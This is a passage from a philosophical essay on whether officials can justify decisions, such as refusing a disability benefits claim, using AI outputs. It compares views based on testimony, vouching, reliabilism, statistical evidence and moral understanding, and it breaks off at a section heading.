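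For the third step, they cite near-agreement among philosophers and add their own explanation, drawn from Wittgenstein, that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and something that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such signs. They say readers can reject this explanation and need only agree that machines are not full moral agents. The writers they quote on this point make claims of different strength. Deborah Johnson says that computer systems can never be moral agents, but Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä report only a majority view about present-day systems. If later systems could be responsible, the argument would no longer apply to them.

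The second step is more doubtful. The two-year-old fails to assert that the house is on fire because he doesn't grasp what follows, not because nobody could punish him. A six-year-old girl who says there is a man at the door does seem to assert it, although we would hold her much less responsible than an adult. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT could already sometimes produce the right consequences of calling something red, but reply that it could not stop at a red light or be responsible if it failed to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the reply has to depend on responsibility alone. They also mention that people who make bad claims may be excluded from later discussions. An agency can likewise stop using a system, but that seems more like replacing a faulty boiler than holding someone to account. The second step doesn't follow simply from a speaker's need to understand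 the consequences of her words, though it is plausible if asserting something requires someone to blame for it.

Suppose the benefits agency's medical director vouches for the system, and when the applicant disputes its output, the director replies that the machine said so. Sparrow and Flenady explain what is wrong with this reply using the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justification and exculpation. A justification shows that there was good reason for a claim, while an exculpation shows only that the speaker should not be blamed for making it. "The machine said so" is at most an exculpation. To justify relying on the output, the director would have to give her reasons for thinking the system reliable. When Nickel sends Macy to Frost, Frost takes over defending the claim. The director has nobody comparable to send the applicant to, so she remains responsible for defending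 her own claim.

Sparrow and Flenady accept that people may go on using AI systems. A community can decide who may vouch for a system and on what terms. Whoever vouches for it will usually need some way of telling whether it is working properly, and a suitable place in a network of relationships, such as membership of a professional body or a record of sound judgement. She need not be able to explain all its workings, and having watched it perform reliably over time may be enough. The third view covers how much reliability she would have to show.

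Even then, they think the gap can only be "plastered over". The community may later find that it was irresponsible to rely on a system it had approved, much as later judges may overturn a common-law ruling. Approving a system for one purpose also doesn't settle what else people may conclude from its outputs. Their example is predictive policing. If police use a system's outputs to justify arresting members of a minority they have long over-policed, it isn't enough for engineers to testify that the system works. A benefits system could raise the same problem. If past officers were unfair to people with mental illness, the system might predict those officers' decisions very well, but vouching for its predictions would not show that the refusals were right.

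### Whether an output can be a reason without a voucher

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Sparrow and Flenady write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine. But Brandom allows that a listener can learn from the parrot, and nobody has to vouch for the parrot first. Similarly, a walker might find an abandoned weather station whose maker died long ago. If she tests its thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, and it reads correctly both times, she has a good reason to believe the next reading, although she has nobody's word for it.

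Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she has vouched for the thermometer herself. They do say that someone who forms beliefs from a machine's outputs is responsible for doing so. But she would be equally responsible for a belief she formed from tree rings or smoke. If taking responsibility for your own inferences counts as vouching, then all evidence needs someone to vouch for it, and the argument doesn't set machines apart from other sources of evidence.

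A narrower version of the second view still holds. An output can be evidence without being testimony, but whoever relies on it has to supply and defend the step from the output to the conclusion. The walker can do this privately as long as the conclusion affects only her own plans. If she tells a party of climbers that the pass will be free of ice, they can ask her why they should believe it, and she must defend her reliance on the thermometer or admit that she can't. The officer is in this position from the start because she owes the applicant an answer. The second view is therefore much stronger as an account of how to justify a decision to someone else than of what it is reasonable to believe.

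Sparrow and Flenady also claim that AI outputs have no conceptual content. They cite *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as a book-length case for the opposite view but don't discuss its arguments. Cappelen and Dever's view looks more plausible in the case of the letter of reasons. If the letter includes the sentence "The doctor's report states that you can cook a meal unaided", the applicant understands it, can compare it with the report and may find that it is false. Perhaps the sentence gets its meaning from the people who speak the language, as it would if someone who couldn't read had copied it out. But an anonymous letter has content even when nobody will answer for it, so a person could accept that AI outputs are meaningful and still think that someone has to vouch for them.

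### Whether testimony has to come from a person

Freiman finds that most theories of testimony assume a human speaker. They require the speaker to intend to convey something, to be someone we can assess as rational and responsible, and to be someone hearers can trust. Trust here means more than relying on something to work. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, describes it as something a person can let down or betray, and Karen Jones denied that we can take this attitude towards machinery.

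People nevertheless form beliefs from what machines produce. Freiman believes his car navigation system when it announces that a road is closed, and he reports changing his views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a traveller who discovers there is no live speaker may still have good grounds for believing them. Lackey's definition allows a communication to count as testimony if hearers reasonably take it to convey information, whether or not the speaker intended it to. That would seem to include chatbots, but she restricts testimony to persons.

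Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that state a proposition, are generated and delivered without direct human involvement, and seem to the hearer like something a human would say. Freiman and Miller had earlier discussed "quasi-testimony" in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). Under this notion, devices can assert or testify under some conditions but are not treated as the same as humans. Weng Hong accepts AI testimony in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) and argues that the intermediate notion is unnecessary.

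These proposals conflict with the second view less than they appear to. Freiman doesn't attribute human-like agency to AI systems, and he says his category is compatible with tracing responsibility back to people. He could agree with Sparrow and Flenady that the navigation system can't answer for what it told the driver about the road, and still hold that philosophers need a way to describe what the driver learned from it.

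In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Ian Bell objects to both Freiman's category and Hauswald's revision because defining AI-testimony doesn't tell anyone which outputs to believe. Freiman's definition may also exclude cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, then picks one and hands it in. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, a human was arguably directly involved, so it may not be AI-testimony on Freiman's definition. The officer's signed letter raises the same difficulty. It may not count as AI-testimony because she read it and sent it out, but the applicant may still want to know whether she contributed anything except her signature.

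Bell would model AI systems as human testifiers only for questions where the differences between the two don't matter. The differences he lists include sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's own mistakes, and being a suitable target for resentment. These may matter little if the agency wants to know which of two systems is more likely to be right, but they matter a great deal if the applicant wants to know who has to answer for the refusal. For that purpose, the officer should not treat the system as a colleague.

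Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, opposes Hauswald's proposal to count language models as epistemic authorities if they are reliable enough. Mizrahi's first argument is that if the models are "bullshit machines", their outputs do not deserve epistemic respect. The second is that if they cannot take responsibility or be accountable for their outputs, they should not have the status of authorities. This second argument depends on a connection between being accountable and being likely to be right. Goldberg's mechanism provides one for human speakers, but a well-tested system could have an excellent record without being accountable to anyone. The argument would work better against giving a language model justificatory authority, since that includes the duty to answer for the reasons.

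### Whether the provider could answer

If the system can't answer for its outputs, perhaps the company behind it can. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google could not avoid liability by pointing out that users can check the summaries. In an earlier case, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later withdrew. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the people or organisations that deploy them.

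Such rulings show that a company can be responsible for statements that none of its employees wrote. But the two companies disowned the outputs rather than vouching for them, and the courts held them responsible anyway. Liability is also different from having reasons to give. Air Canada could honour the discount without showing that the chatbot had stated its policy correctly. The benefits applicant might welcome compensation from the system's supplier, but the money would not tell him whether he met the conditions for support.

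The supplier could defend the system's general record, but it has never looked at the applicant's file and has no power to decide what the rules require, so someone else still has to assert that he does not qualify. The agency is better placed to do so because it deploys the system and makes the decision. The sixth view addresses whether an agency can give reasons as an institution and whether it may blame an officer for outputs she couldn't control.

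### The percentage, the list and the letter

If the officer has only the percentage, she can offer it to the applicant as evidence. The system can't defend that figure, but she can refer him to whoever at the agency tested and approved it, and that person can defend the system's general record. The officer must still defend the step from a 20 per cent chance to a refusal.

Nickel adapts an example from Lawlor that shows why this step needs a person. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still safe to eat. A brain-wave detector accurately shows him that Serena believes they are. But he may have had food poisoning recently and so need more certainty than she does. If Serena tells him the leftovers are safe, knowing what he needs, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard as well as her own. The percentage is like the detector's reading because nobody has adjusted it to what this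 applicant stands to lose. The officer has to decide whether a one-in-five chance that the applicant qualifies is low enough to refuse him.

The list of factors gives her more claims to vouch for, and she may be entitled to make only some of them. She can check the employment record and assert that the applicant recently worked part-time, and she can argue from the rules that this counts against him. But if she also tells him that the part-time work lowered his score, she is vouching for the software that produced the list. That software is separate from the system that produced the percentage, so someone who has tested only that system can't vouch for the list.

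In the third version, the officer vouches for the letter by signing it. In Brandom's terms, she commits herself to each of its claims and to what follows from them. If the letter treats preparing a sandwich as cooking a meal, she must accept that reading for the next applicant too, or explain the difference. If the applicant objects that the doctor saw him on a good day, she has to defend the paragraph in question or withdraw it, and can't excuse it by saying that the system wrote it. If she can defend every part of the letter, people who hold the second view need not object that a machine drafted it, because the applicant now has a human being's assertion.

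The second view is therefore more permissive about the letter than strict preemption. An officer who refused the application because of the percentage and studied the letter only afterwards could still sign it as a defence of the refusal, provided that she didn't present it as a record of how she had decided. An officer who signs without reading takes on the same commitments, but she has no entitlement to them, because she can't defend the letter's reasons when the applicant questions them.

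## Third view: the system is an instrument and the human justifies by its reliability

On the third view, an AI system is an instrument, like a thermometer. A doctor who tells a patient that he has a fever can show him the reading and, if he doubts it, tell him how accurate the thermometer is. She can do the same with a blood test even if she couldn't describe its chemistry. Similarly, the officer justifies the refusal by showing that the system is reliable for claims like this one, and she doesn't need to know how it reached its output. Anyone who vouched for the system would have to show the same thing.

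*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls the medical version the Validation View. It holds that a clinician may use an AI device's output if the device meets the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. Supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs even though decades of research have not shown how they work, and that randomised trials showing they do work are enough to justify this. The same kind of testing is possible for AI systems. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2026) notes that testers can measure a system's accuracy and fairness by comparing a large set of its outputs with existing data, without knowing how the system works.

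### Reliabilism and its computational version

The theory behind this view is reliabilism. In the simplest form of reliabilism, which goes back to Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as perception or memory, but not guessing or wishful thinking. Justification depends on how often the process gets things right, not on what the believer can say in its defence.

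Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to simple reliabilism, from 1980, is about a man called Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, but it seems irrational to many philosophers. An officer would be in Norman's position if her agency's system happened to be reliable but nobody had tested it.

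Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computers in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Under Goldman's formula, which they kept almost unchanged, a researcher's belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, the belief is about the results of a computer simulation, and the process is the simulation itself. They called this computational reliabilism, and Durán later extended it to algorithms in general. *Beyond transparency* (2025) explains that the justification comes from "reliability indicators", facts outside the algorithm such as testing methods, performance figures and the competence of the people who built it.

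*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts Durán's indicators into three groups. The first, technical robustness, covers how developers designed, built and maintained the system. The benefits agency might check whether the output stays the same when a clerk scans the same form twice. The second, scientific practice, covers whether the system implements established theory or experts have assessed it against what their field knows. A rehabilitation specialist could judge whether hospital visits are a sensible sign of disability. The third group is social and covers how different communities come to accept the system and its outputs. This seems the weakest, since agencies may have bought a system only because another agency did.

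These indicators give the officer what Norman lacked, a reason she can offer when the applicant asks why she relied on the system. They can also count against a system even when people understand how it works. *Beyond transparency* discusses an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Durán argues that if transparency were enough for justification, it would justify believing the algorithm's verdict on a suspect. Under computational reliabilism, he argues, the algorithm counts as unreliable, so nobody is justified in believing its verdict.

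Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) and reached a more cautious conclusion than the Validation View. In its summary of the article, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes trusting an algorithm enough to believe it from trusting it enough to act on it. Durán and Jongsma argue that even a reliable algorithm's output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a diagnosis or treatment, and that the physician has to interpret it using what she knows about the patient. So two of the theory's main defenders would not let the officer refuse the claim just by citing the system's record.

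### Instrument, expert or both

Many writers compare AI systems with human experts instead of thermometers. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't fully follow, so they might reasonably trust an opaque system too. Éloïse Boisseau rejects this analogy in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), particularly the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts because both are somewhat opaque. In her description of an earlier talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also criticizes people who present such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

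Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that a system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI systems are experts. They argue that Boisseau's objections to the analogy fail, and that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. If they are right, the officer could defer to the system as she would to a better judge and still defend relying on it as she would defend relying on a blood test. The track-record argument for deference already allows her to do both.

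But Boisseau has a point about opacity. A doctor is opaque to her patient, but another doctor can usually follow her reasoning and tell the patient whether it makes sense. In the hospital case that Lim and colleagues imagine, nobody, including the system's designers, can fully explain how it gets from symptoms to a recommendation. A patient who trusts a doctor without understanding her is relying partly on colleagues who do understand her, and he has no such colleagues to rely on when the advice comes from the system.

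The comparison with familiar instruments has a similar weakness. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so anyone who knows how a mercury thermometer works can predict that it will fail below that temperature. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which disability claims a trained system will get wrong. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scientists justify their reliance on instruments and on experts in different ways, and that neither way applies to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, uses nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for studying molecules, to examine whether machine learning can meet the norms scientists use to judge detection instruments.

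Treating the system as an instrument avoids the need to trust it as one would trust a colleague. Scientists constantly use results they can't check, and on a widespread account this is acceptable because they trust colleagues who can be held accountable. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this account fails when the results come from an opaque AI application, because the application isn't an agent and so isn't a suitable object of trust. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, because scientists rely on it and don't need to trust it to do so. But AlphaFold2 is a favourable case, because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. A benefits agency has no equally independent way to measure whether someone can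 "reliably" cook a meal.

### The rare condition

Suppose the agency tests a system on 1,000 old files that a panel of specialists has reassessed. The system is right on 950 of them, so the agency calls it 95 per cent reliable. But it is right on only 60 of the 100 files from applicants with a rare condition, compared with 890 of the other 900, or 98.9 per cent. If our applicant has the rare condition, the 95 per cent figure is accurate for the test as a whole but badly overstates the support for refusing him.

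Even 60 per cent is too generous, because it counts correct approvals as well as correct refusals. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people with the condition qualify for support and 40 don't:

| Applicants with the rare condition | System advises refusal | System advises approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who qualify | 35 | 25 |
| 40 who do not qualify | 35 | 5 |

The system is right in 60 cases, 35 refusals and 25 approvals. But it advised 70 refusals, and half of them were wrong. So when it advises refusing someone with this condition, that person is as likely to qualify as not.

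Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss a similar problem for a person and a system working together. They call the pair complementary if it makes fewer errors than either would alone, and treat past complementarity as one indicator that the pair is reliable. But they warn that a good overall result can hide failures in particular groups. Complementarity is also relative, so a poor officer and a poor system can achieve it by making slightly fewer errors together than either would alone. The authors also say that their claims about reliability concern the process, not any single use of it.

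Reliabilists face a more general version of this difficulty, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism doesn't specify which type to use. The officer's belief comes from "using the system", but also from "using the system on someone with the rare condition" and "using it on someone with the condition who recently worked part-time".

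A narrower type resembles the applicant more closely but leaves fewer test files. With 60 right out of 100, the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If only eight files also match his work history and the system got five of them right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. The narrowest type contains only his own file, so it has no success rate. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest type that has enough files to measure and a reason to be treated separately. The rare condition qualifies if, for instance, its symptoms come and go, so that a single medical examination can mislead. The officer needs some medical knowledge to see this, so she can't decide which success rate to cite using only the system's test results.

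### Statistical evidence about individuals

Even if the agency had the right figure for this applicant, it's not obvious that a figure about a group can justify a decision about him. Judith Thomson discussed this problem in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and makes Mrs Smith crash. She can't tell whose taxi it was, but six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. So it is more likely than not that a Red Cab driver caused the crash, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet most people think a court should not make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone.

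A witness who saw a red taxi would be different, and Thomson explained the difference causally. If the taxi was red, its colour helps explain why the witness reports a red taxi. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection with this crash and would have been the same if a green cab had caused it.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher discussed a related idea, sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. Beliefs based only on the number of cabs are not sensitive. But Enoch and his co-authors doubted that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and pointed to incentives instead. If a court decided such cases by the number of cabs, a driver's care on the road would make almost no difference to whether his company had to pay.

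A benefits system's percentage falls between the cab figures and the witness. It is based on the applicant's own form and doctor's report, so a different medical condition could have produced a different percentage. On the 900 ordinary files, where the system makes only 10 mistakes, a refusal is usually sensitive to whether the person qualifies. It isn't sensitive for people with the rare condition, because the system advised refusing 35 of the 60 who qualify. It would probably have advised refusing this applicant even if he qualified, so its advice about him resembles the cab figures.

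The incentive argument applies less directly to a refusal of support, which isn't a penalty for bad conduct. But an applicant would have little reason to get a specialist's letter if the system's output hardly depended on it.

Accurate percentages also raise a problem. Suppose exactly one in five applicants who score 20 per cent qualifies. An officer who refuses everyone with that score knows that a fifth of those refusals will be wrong, but she doesn't know which ones. The score may be an acceptable basis for deciding whom to call for a medical examination, because the examination can still identify the people who qualify. It is much harder to accept as the only ground for a refusal when a phone call to the doctor might show whether this man qualifies. So a percentage can justify some decisions about individuals, depending on what they stand to lose and how easily the decision-maker could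 find out more.

Doctors face the same question. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that when the stakes are high, using an AI system that is reliable but opaque undermines the doctor's knowledge. Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a validated system, but not when she and her patient are supposed to decide together. In a case he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and the doctor can't tell her why this is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm adds that no statistical output can settle what is best for a patient, since that also depends on what she values. An applicant's values matter less to the benefits officer's decision, because the rules determine who qualifies.

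### Whether human judgement is any different

Defenders of the instrument view can reply that people also rely on general success rates when they trust one another. The officer believes the doctor's report because doctors are usually right, even though the doctor may not know exactly what made her think the applicant could climb stairs. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues against Koskinen that epistemic trust in AI-based science doesn't require full transparency. Robertson takes a similar position in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), arguing that Baron's case for trusting opaque systems is stronger than Fan allows. Baron thinks a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of good results, can make it appropriate to trust a system nobody can explain, while Fan thinks opacity rules this out.

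The reply is right that general reliability provides some justification. Otherwise, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a doctor. Human officers may also do worse than the system on the rare condition. If they would get only 55 of those 100 files right, the agency has a reason to prefer the system. But both methods would still be poor, so the agency also has a reason to look for a third, such as a specialist's assessment, before it refuses anyone with the condition.

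The officer can also question a doctor, so she rarely has to rely on the doctor's general record alone. The doctor's answers are evidence about this man, and they can reveal that his case is of a kind doctors tend to get wrong. With a system that produces only a number, the officer can correct the file and run the system again, but she can't ask what would make the number wrong.

Errors can be distributed differently too. If each officer has her own blind spots, an applicant wrongly refused by one may succeed with another. When every office uses the same system, anyone with a condition it handles badly risks the same error each time they apply. Both arrangements can have a 95 per cent success rate, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

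### When the instrument writes an argument

A thermometer produces one reading, which anyone can compare with the temperature. But a letter of reasons contains many claims, and testing only whether the final advice was right does not measure how reliable those claims are. A system could correctly advise refusal and still misquote the doctor's report in its letter.

The agency could also test the claims. Suppose each letter makes ten statements about the file, each with a 98 per cent chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. Then about 18 per cent of letters will contain at least one false statement. An officer who reported only that the statements are 98 per cent reliable would mislead the applicant about the letter as a whole.

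Some of the letter's sentences can't be tested this way. An assessor can check whether the letter quotes the doctor's report correctly, but there is no reference measurement for a claim that someone who can cook only on good days cannot cook "reliably", because that claim is an interpretation of the rules. The agency could find out how often tribunals agree with such interpretations, but the officer would then be predicting a tribunal's decision instead of giving the argument for that reading of the rule.

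If the officer checks the letter against the file, the instrument is the officer using the system, and the agency has to test the two together. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, Barot (2024) counts users' biased trust in a system among the key obstacles to effective human oversight. A well-written letter could make the combination worse by persuading the officer to stop checking. But when she checks the argument and relies on what she finds, her justification no longer depends only on the system's reliability.

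### What she could tell the applicant

The instrument view fits the bare percentage best. The officer can tell the applicant that specialists reassessed 1,000 files and reached the same result as the system on 950. If he has the rare condition, she must instead give him the figures for that condition. Only half of those refusals were correct, so she can't justify refusing him on the system's advice alone. If he is an ordinary applicant, the record gives her strong grounds to believe he doesn't qualify. He can dispute the test or argue that he belongs to a group it left out.

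The list of factors adds nothing to that defence unless someone has tested the software that produced it. The officer might still use the list to spot a possible mistake. If the applicant's main complaint is the rare condition and the list doesn't mention it, she has some reason to suspect that the system handled his file as an ordinary one, and to send the file to a specialist.

The officer can still cite the system's record to support the letter's conclusion. If the agency has also tested the letters sentence by sentence and found almost no errors, a reliabilist could say that she is justified in believing a letter she hasn't read. She could then sign it as she might pass on a laboratory result, provided she told the applicant that this was what her signature meant.

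## Fourth view: the human must understand the reasons and decide on them

An officer might sign a refusal letter without reading it because the agency has tested such letters and found almost no errors. She may well be right about the applicant, but on the fourth view she can't justify refusing him unless she understands why the reasons in the letter support a refusal and refuses him for those reasons.

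Understanding the reasons and deciding on them are separate requirements. An officer who refused because of the percentage might later study the letter and understand it perfectly, but she didn't decide on its reasons. Her colleague might refuse because the letter cites a paragraph of the doctor's report, without knowing what that paragraph has to do with the rules. The colleague decided on the letter's reason, but she couldn't explain why it is a reason.

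### Having good reasons and deciding on others

Suppose a juror has followed the evidence against a man accused of burglary. His fingerprints were on the safe, and the police found the stolen watches in his garage. She could present this evidence as well as the prosecutor did. But she made up her mind when she saw the tattoo on his neck, and she would have thought him guilty even if the fingerprints had been someone else's. She has good reasons for her belief, but she bases it on the tattoo.

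Asking what the juror would have believed if the evidence had been different can help show what the belief was based on, but it doesn't define basing and can mislead. Another juror might find the fingerprints convincing and also be prejudiced enough to convict without them. She would have believed the man guilty either way, even though the fingerprints are what actually convinced her.

The applicant has a practical interest in the actual basis for the decision, which people who hold the fifth view think is irrelevant as long as good reasons exist. If the officer really refused because of the percentage, the applicant could refute every paragraph of the letter without changing her mind, because the percentage would still be 20.

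Dina Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that anyone who uses an AI output in a decision has a duty to evaluate it as a reason before acting, so that they do the right thing for the right reason. In her example, you will adopt an animal you can't see, but only if it is a dog. A system with a high reported success rate processes a photograph and gives a percentage for "dog". All the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, so the system is really detecting snow, but you don't know this. If you take the animal home and it turns out to be a dog, you were right only by luck.

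Babushkina contrasts this duty with a readiness to take the blame. A parent who promises to take the blame if the animal bites her children has done nothing to prevent the bite. The same criticism applies to an officer who vouches for a letter without checking it.

Babushkina also thinks that nobody should use AI in decisions without some additional way of checking the truth, partly because its outputs don't guarantee true beliefs. But a doctor's examination doesn't guarantee them either, so the same argument would rule out relying on one without a further check. The duty to evaluate an output is easier to accept, but someone who regards the system as an instrument could also accept it, and could evaluate the percentage by finding out how the system performs on claims like this one. The fourth view needs another argument to show that the officer has to understand the reasons for the refusal.

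### What understanding adds

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". An example is a friend telling you that eating meat is wrong without saying why. It seems odder to give up meat just because she says so than to believe her when she says that animals suffer. Hills accepts that a trustworthy friend can give you moral knowledge through pure moral testimony. But the friend can't usually give you an understanding of why the claim is true, because understanding is a set of abilities that people have to develop through practice.

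Hills lists six. An officer who understood the refusal could:

1. follow the letter's explanation of why the applicant doesn't qualify;
2. give that explanation in her own words;
3. work out from the doctor's findings that he doesn't qualify;
4. reach the right result when the findings are slightly different, for example when someone can cook but has to lie down afterwards;
5. pick out the right reason if she knows only that he doesn't qualify;
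6. do the same for a similar claim with a different result.

An officer who has memorised the letter could repeat its reasons to this applicant, but she would probably fail the fourth and sixth tests on the next file.

Hills connects understanding with acting well. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a person who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he didn't choose the action for the reasons that make it right. So according to Hills, his action is right but lacks moral worth.

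This doesn't yet show that the officer can't justify the refusal, since the shopkeeper who does as he was told has still given the right change, and his customers have nothing to complain about. But the officer owes the applicant an explanation, which takes the abilities on Hills's list. If she knows only that she should refuse, she can't tell him whether it matters that he can cook only on good days. In a talk at Oxford, *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asked whether deferral, or passing a challenge back to the speaker, also works for moral testimony.

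### In defence of moral deference

*Moral Deference* takes the opposite side, arguing that people ought, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, and that deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes required and even admirable. Karen Jones described a man, Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. When women tell him that certain would-be members of their group are sexist, and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. Hills concedes that some people have such poor judgement that they should do as others tell them. She regards understanding as an ideal that people can't always reach.

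Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that a person who learns moral reasons from someone else can act for those reasons. Hills agrees that people can learn the reasons from testimony, but denies that knowing them is enough to act for them. Their disagreement matters for the letter, which gives the officer reasons as well as a conclusion. Julia Markovits defends deference with a medical comparison. If your doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have good reason to take it, and when you do, you seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that this overlooks a difference between the doctor, who responds to evidence about the medicine, and you, who respond to the doctor.

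*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. An officer who has lived with chronic pain may see at once that being able to stand for an hour in a clinic proves little, even if she explains it badly. The wider debate remains open. Lewis (2020) argues that comparisons with troubling cases of non-moral deference do not explain away our discomfort with moral deference. Erich Jones (2025), however, thinks that testimony might be the foundation of all justified moral belief, in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*

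The defenders of deference seem right about what Peter should do. But suppose he sat on the membership committee and had to tell a man why he was rejected. Peter could vote as the women advised, but one of them ought to give the reasons, because she can see them and he can't. An officer who defers to a system has no colleague who can see the reasons and give them in his place.

### Facts and values in one decision

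Hills's argument concerns moral questions, but a benefits claim is partly factual. The officer can take the doctor's word that the applicant can stand at a cooker for 20 minutes. But if the applicant can do so only after taking strong painkillers, whether he can cook "reliably" depends partly on how much hardship the state may expect people to put up with. A letter might present this as settled by the medical findings, and an officer who deferred to it would adopt a value judgement without noticing it.

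Even so, officials aren't free to apply their own moral views. If a higher tribunal has ruled that officers should ignore the effects of painkillers, the officer has to follow the ruling, even if she thinks it harsh. She can cite it to the applicant, but she needs to understand how it applies to him. Her own moral judgement matters more where the rules and rulings leave the question open, which is also where it is hardest to tell from a system's record whether its answer is right.

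### A percentage at the bedside

Physicians already receive AI outputs without reasons. In *Percentages and Reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) analysed what a physician can do with them. They distinguish first-order evidence, such as seeing that it is raining, from higher-order evidence, which indicates that somebody has evidence, such as hearing from a friend that it is raining. They build on a point by Grote and Berens. If two physicians disagree about whether a mole is a melanoma, one can point to its pattern, and the other can reply that he has seen the same pattern in harmless moles. If a system gives only a verdict, the physician can't argue with it in this way and has to go by its success rate.

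Sometimes that is enough. She should follow a system that is always right and overrule one that is right less often than she is. If the two are equally good, she should look at her evidence again and may then keep her diagnosis. The decision is harder in the usual case, where the system is better overall but still makes mistakes. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 85 per cent. She knows if she is tired, if this is a textbook case, and if she noticed something when she examined the patient that the system never received. She knows much less about what makes a case hard for the system. It may fail because the hospital has bought a new camera, and some of its errors may be bizarre. One system classified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99 per cent confidence. So she can often tell when her overall accuracy is a poor guide to the case in front of her, but she can't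 tell when the system's is.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she can't rationally resolve the disagreement, which seems too strong. On the assumptions of the earlier track-record example, the system would be right in about 77 per cent of their disagreements, which gives her some reason to follow it. But she can't be sure that this figure holds for this patient, and it gives her no information about his mole that she could explain to him.

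They also don't think that explanations would solve the problem. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If it highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the physician can't tell whether the system has made a bizarre error or found a connection unknown to medicine. They therefore question whether she should bear ultimate responsibility for catching the system's errors, and suggest that manufacturers and health-care institutions might share it. They think it would also be odd to demand the same explanations during open-heart surgery, when a system recommends a stitching pattern and the surgeon has only minutes.

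Other arguments in medical ethics are based on how explanations help patients. Someone who has just heard that he has cancer may refuse to believe it, and a doctor who can show him how she reached the diagnosis is more likely to persuade him to start treatment. If the treatment makes him ill, he is more likely to persevere when he knows why she chose it. These arguments still leave room for AI. A doctor could use a system as a writer uses a spellchecker, letting it suggest a diagnosis she had missed and then confirming it from her own knowledge. She might also follow an unexplained recommendation for a desperately ill patient who has little to lose and agrees to it.

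A doctor can understand her reasons for choosing a treatment without knowing how it works, so the instrument view's comparison with unexplained drugs doesn't undermine these arguments. A doctor who prescribes lithium for unstable moods can find out who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. She can tell a patient why she expects it to help someone like him, and would reconsider if he were much older than anyone in the trials. With an opaque recommendation, she may not know which facts about him mattered. The officer doesn't need to know how the benefits system works, but she does need to know what about this applicant counts against his claim.

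### Three officers sign the letter

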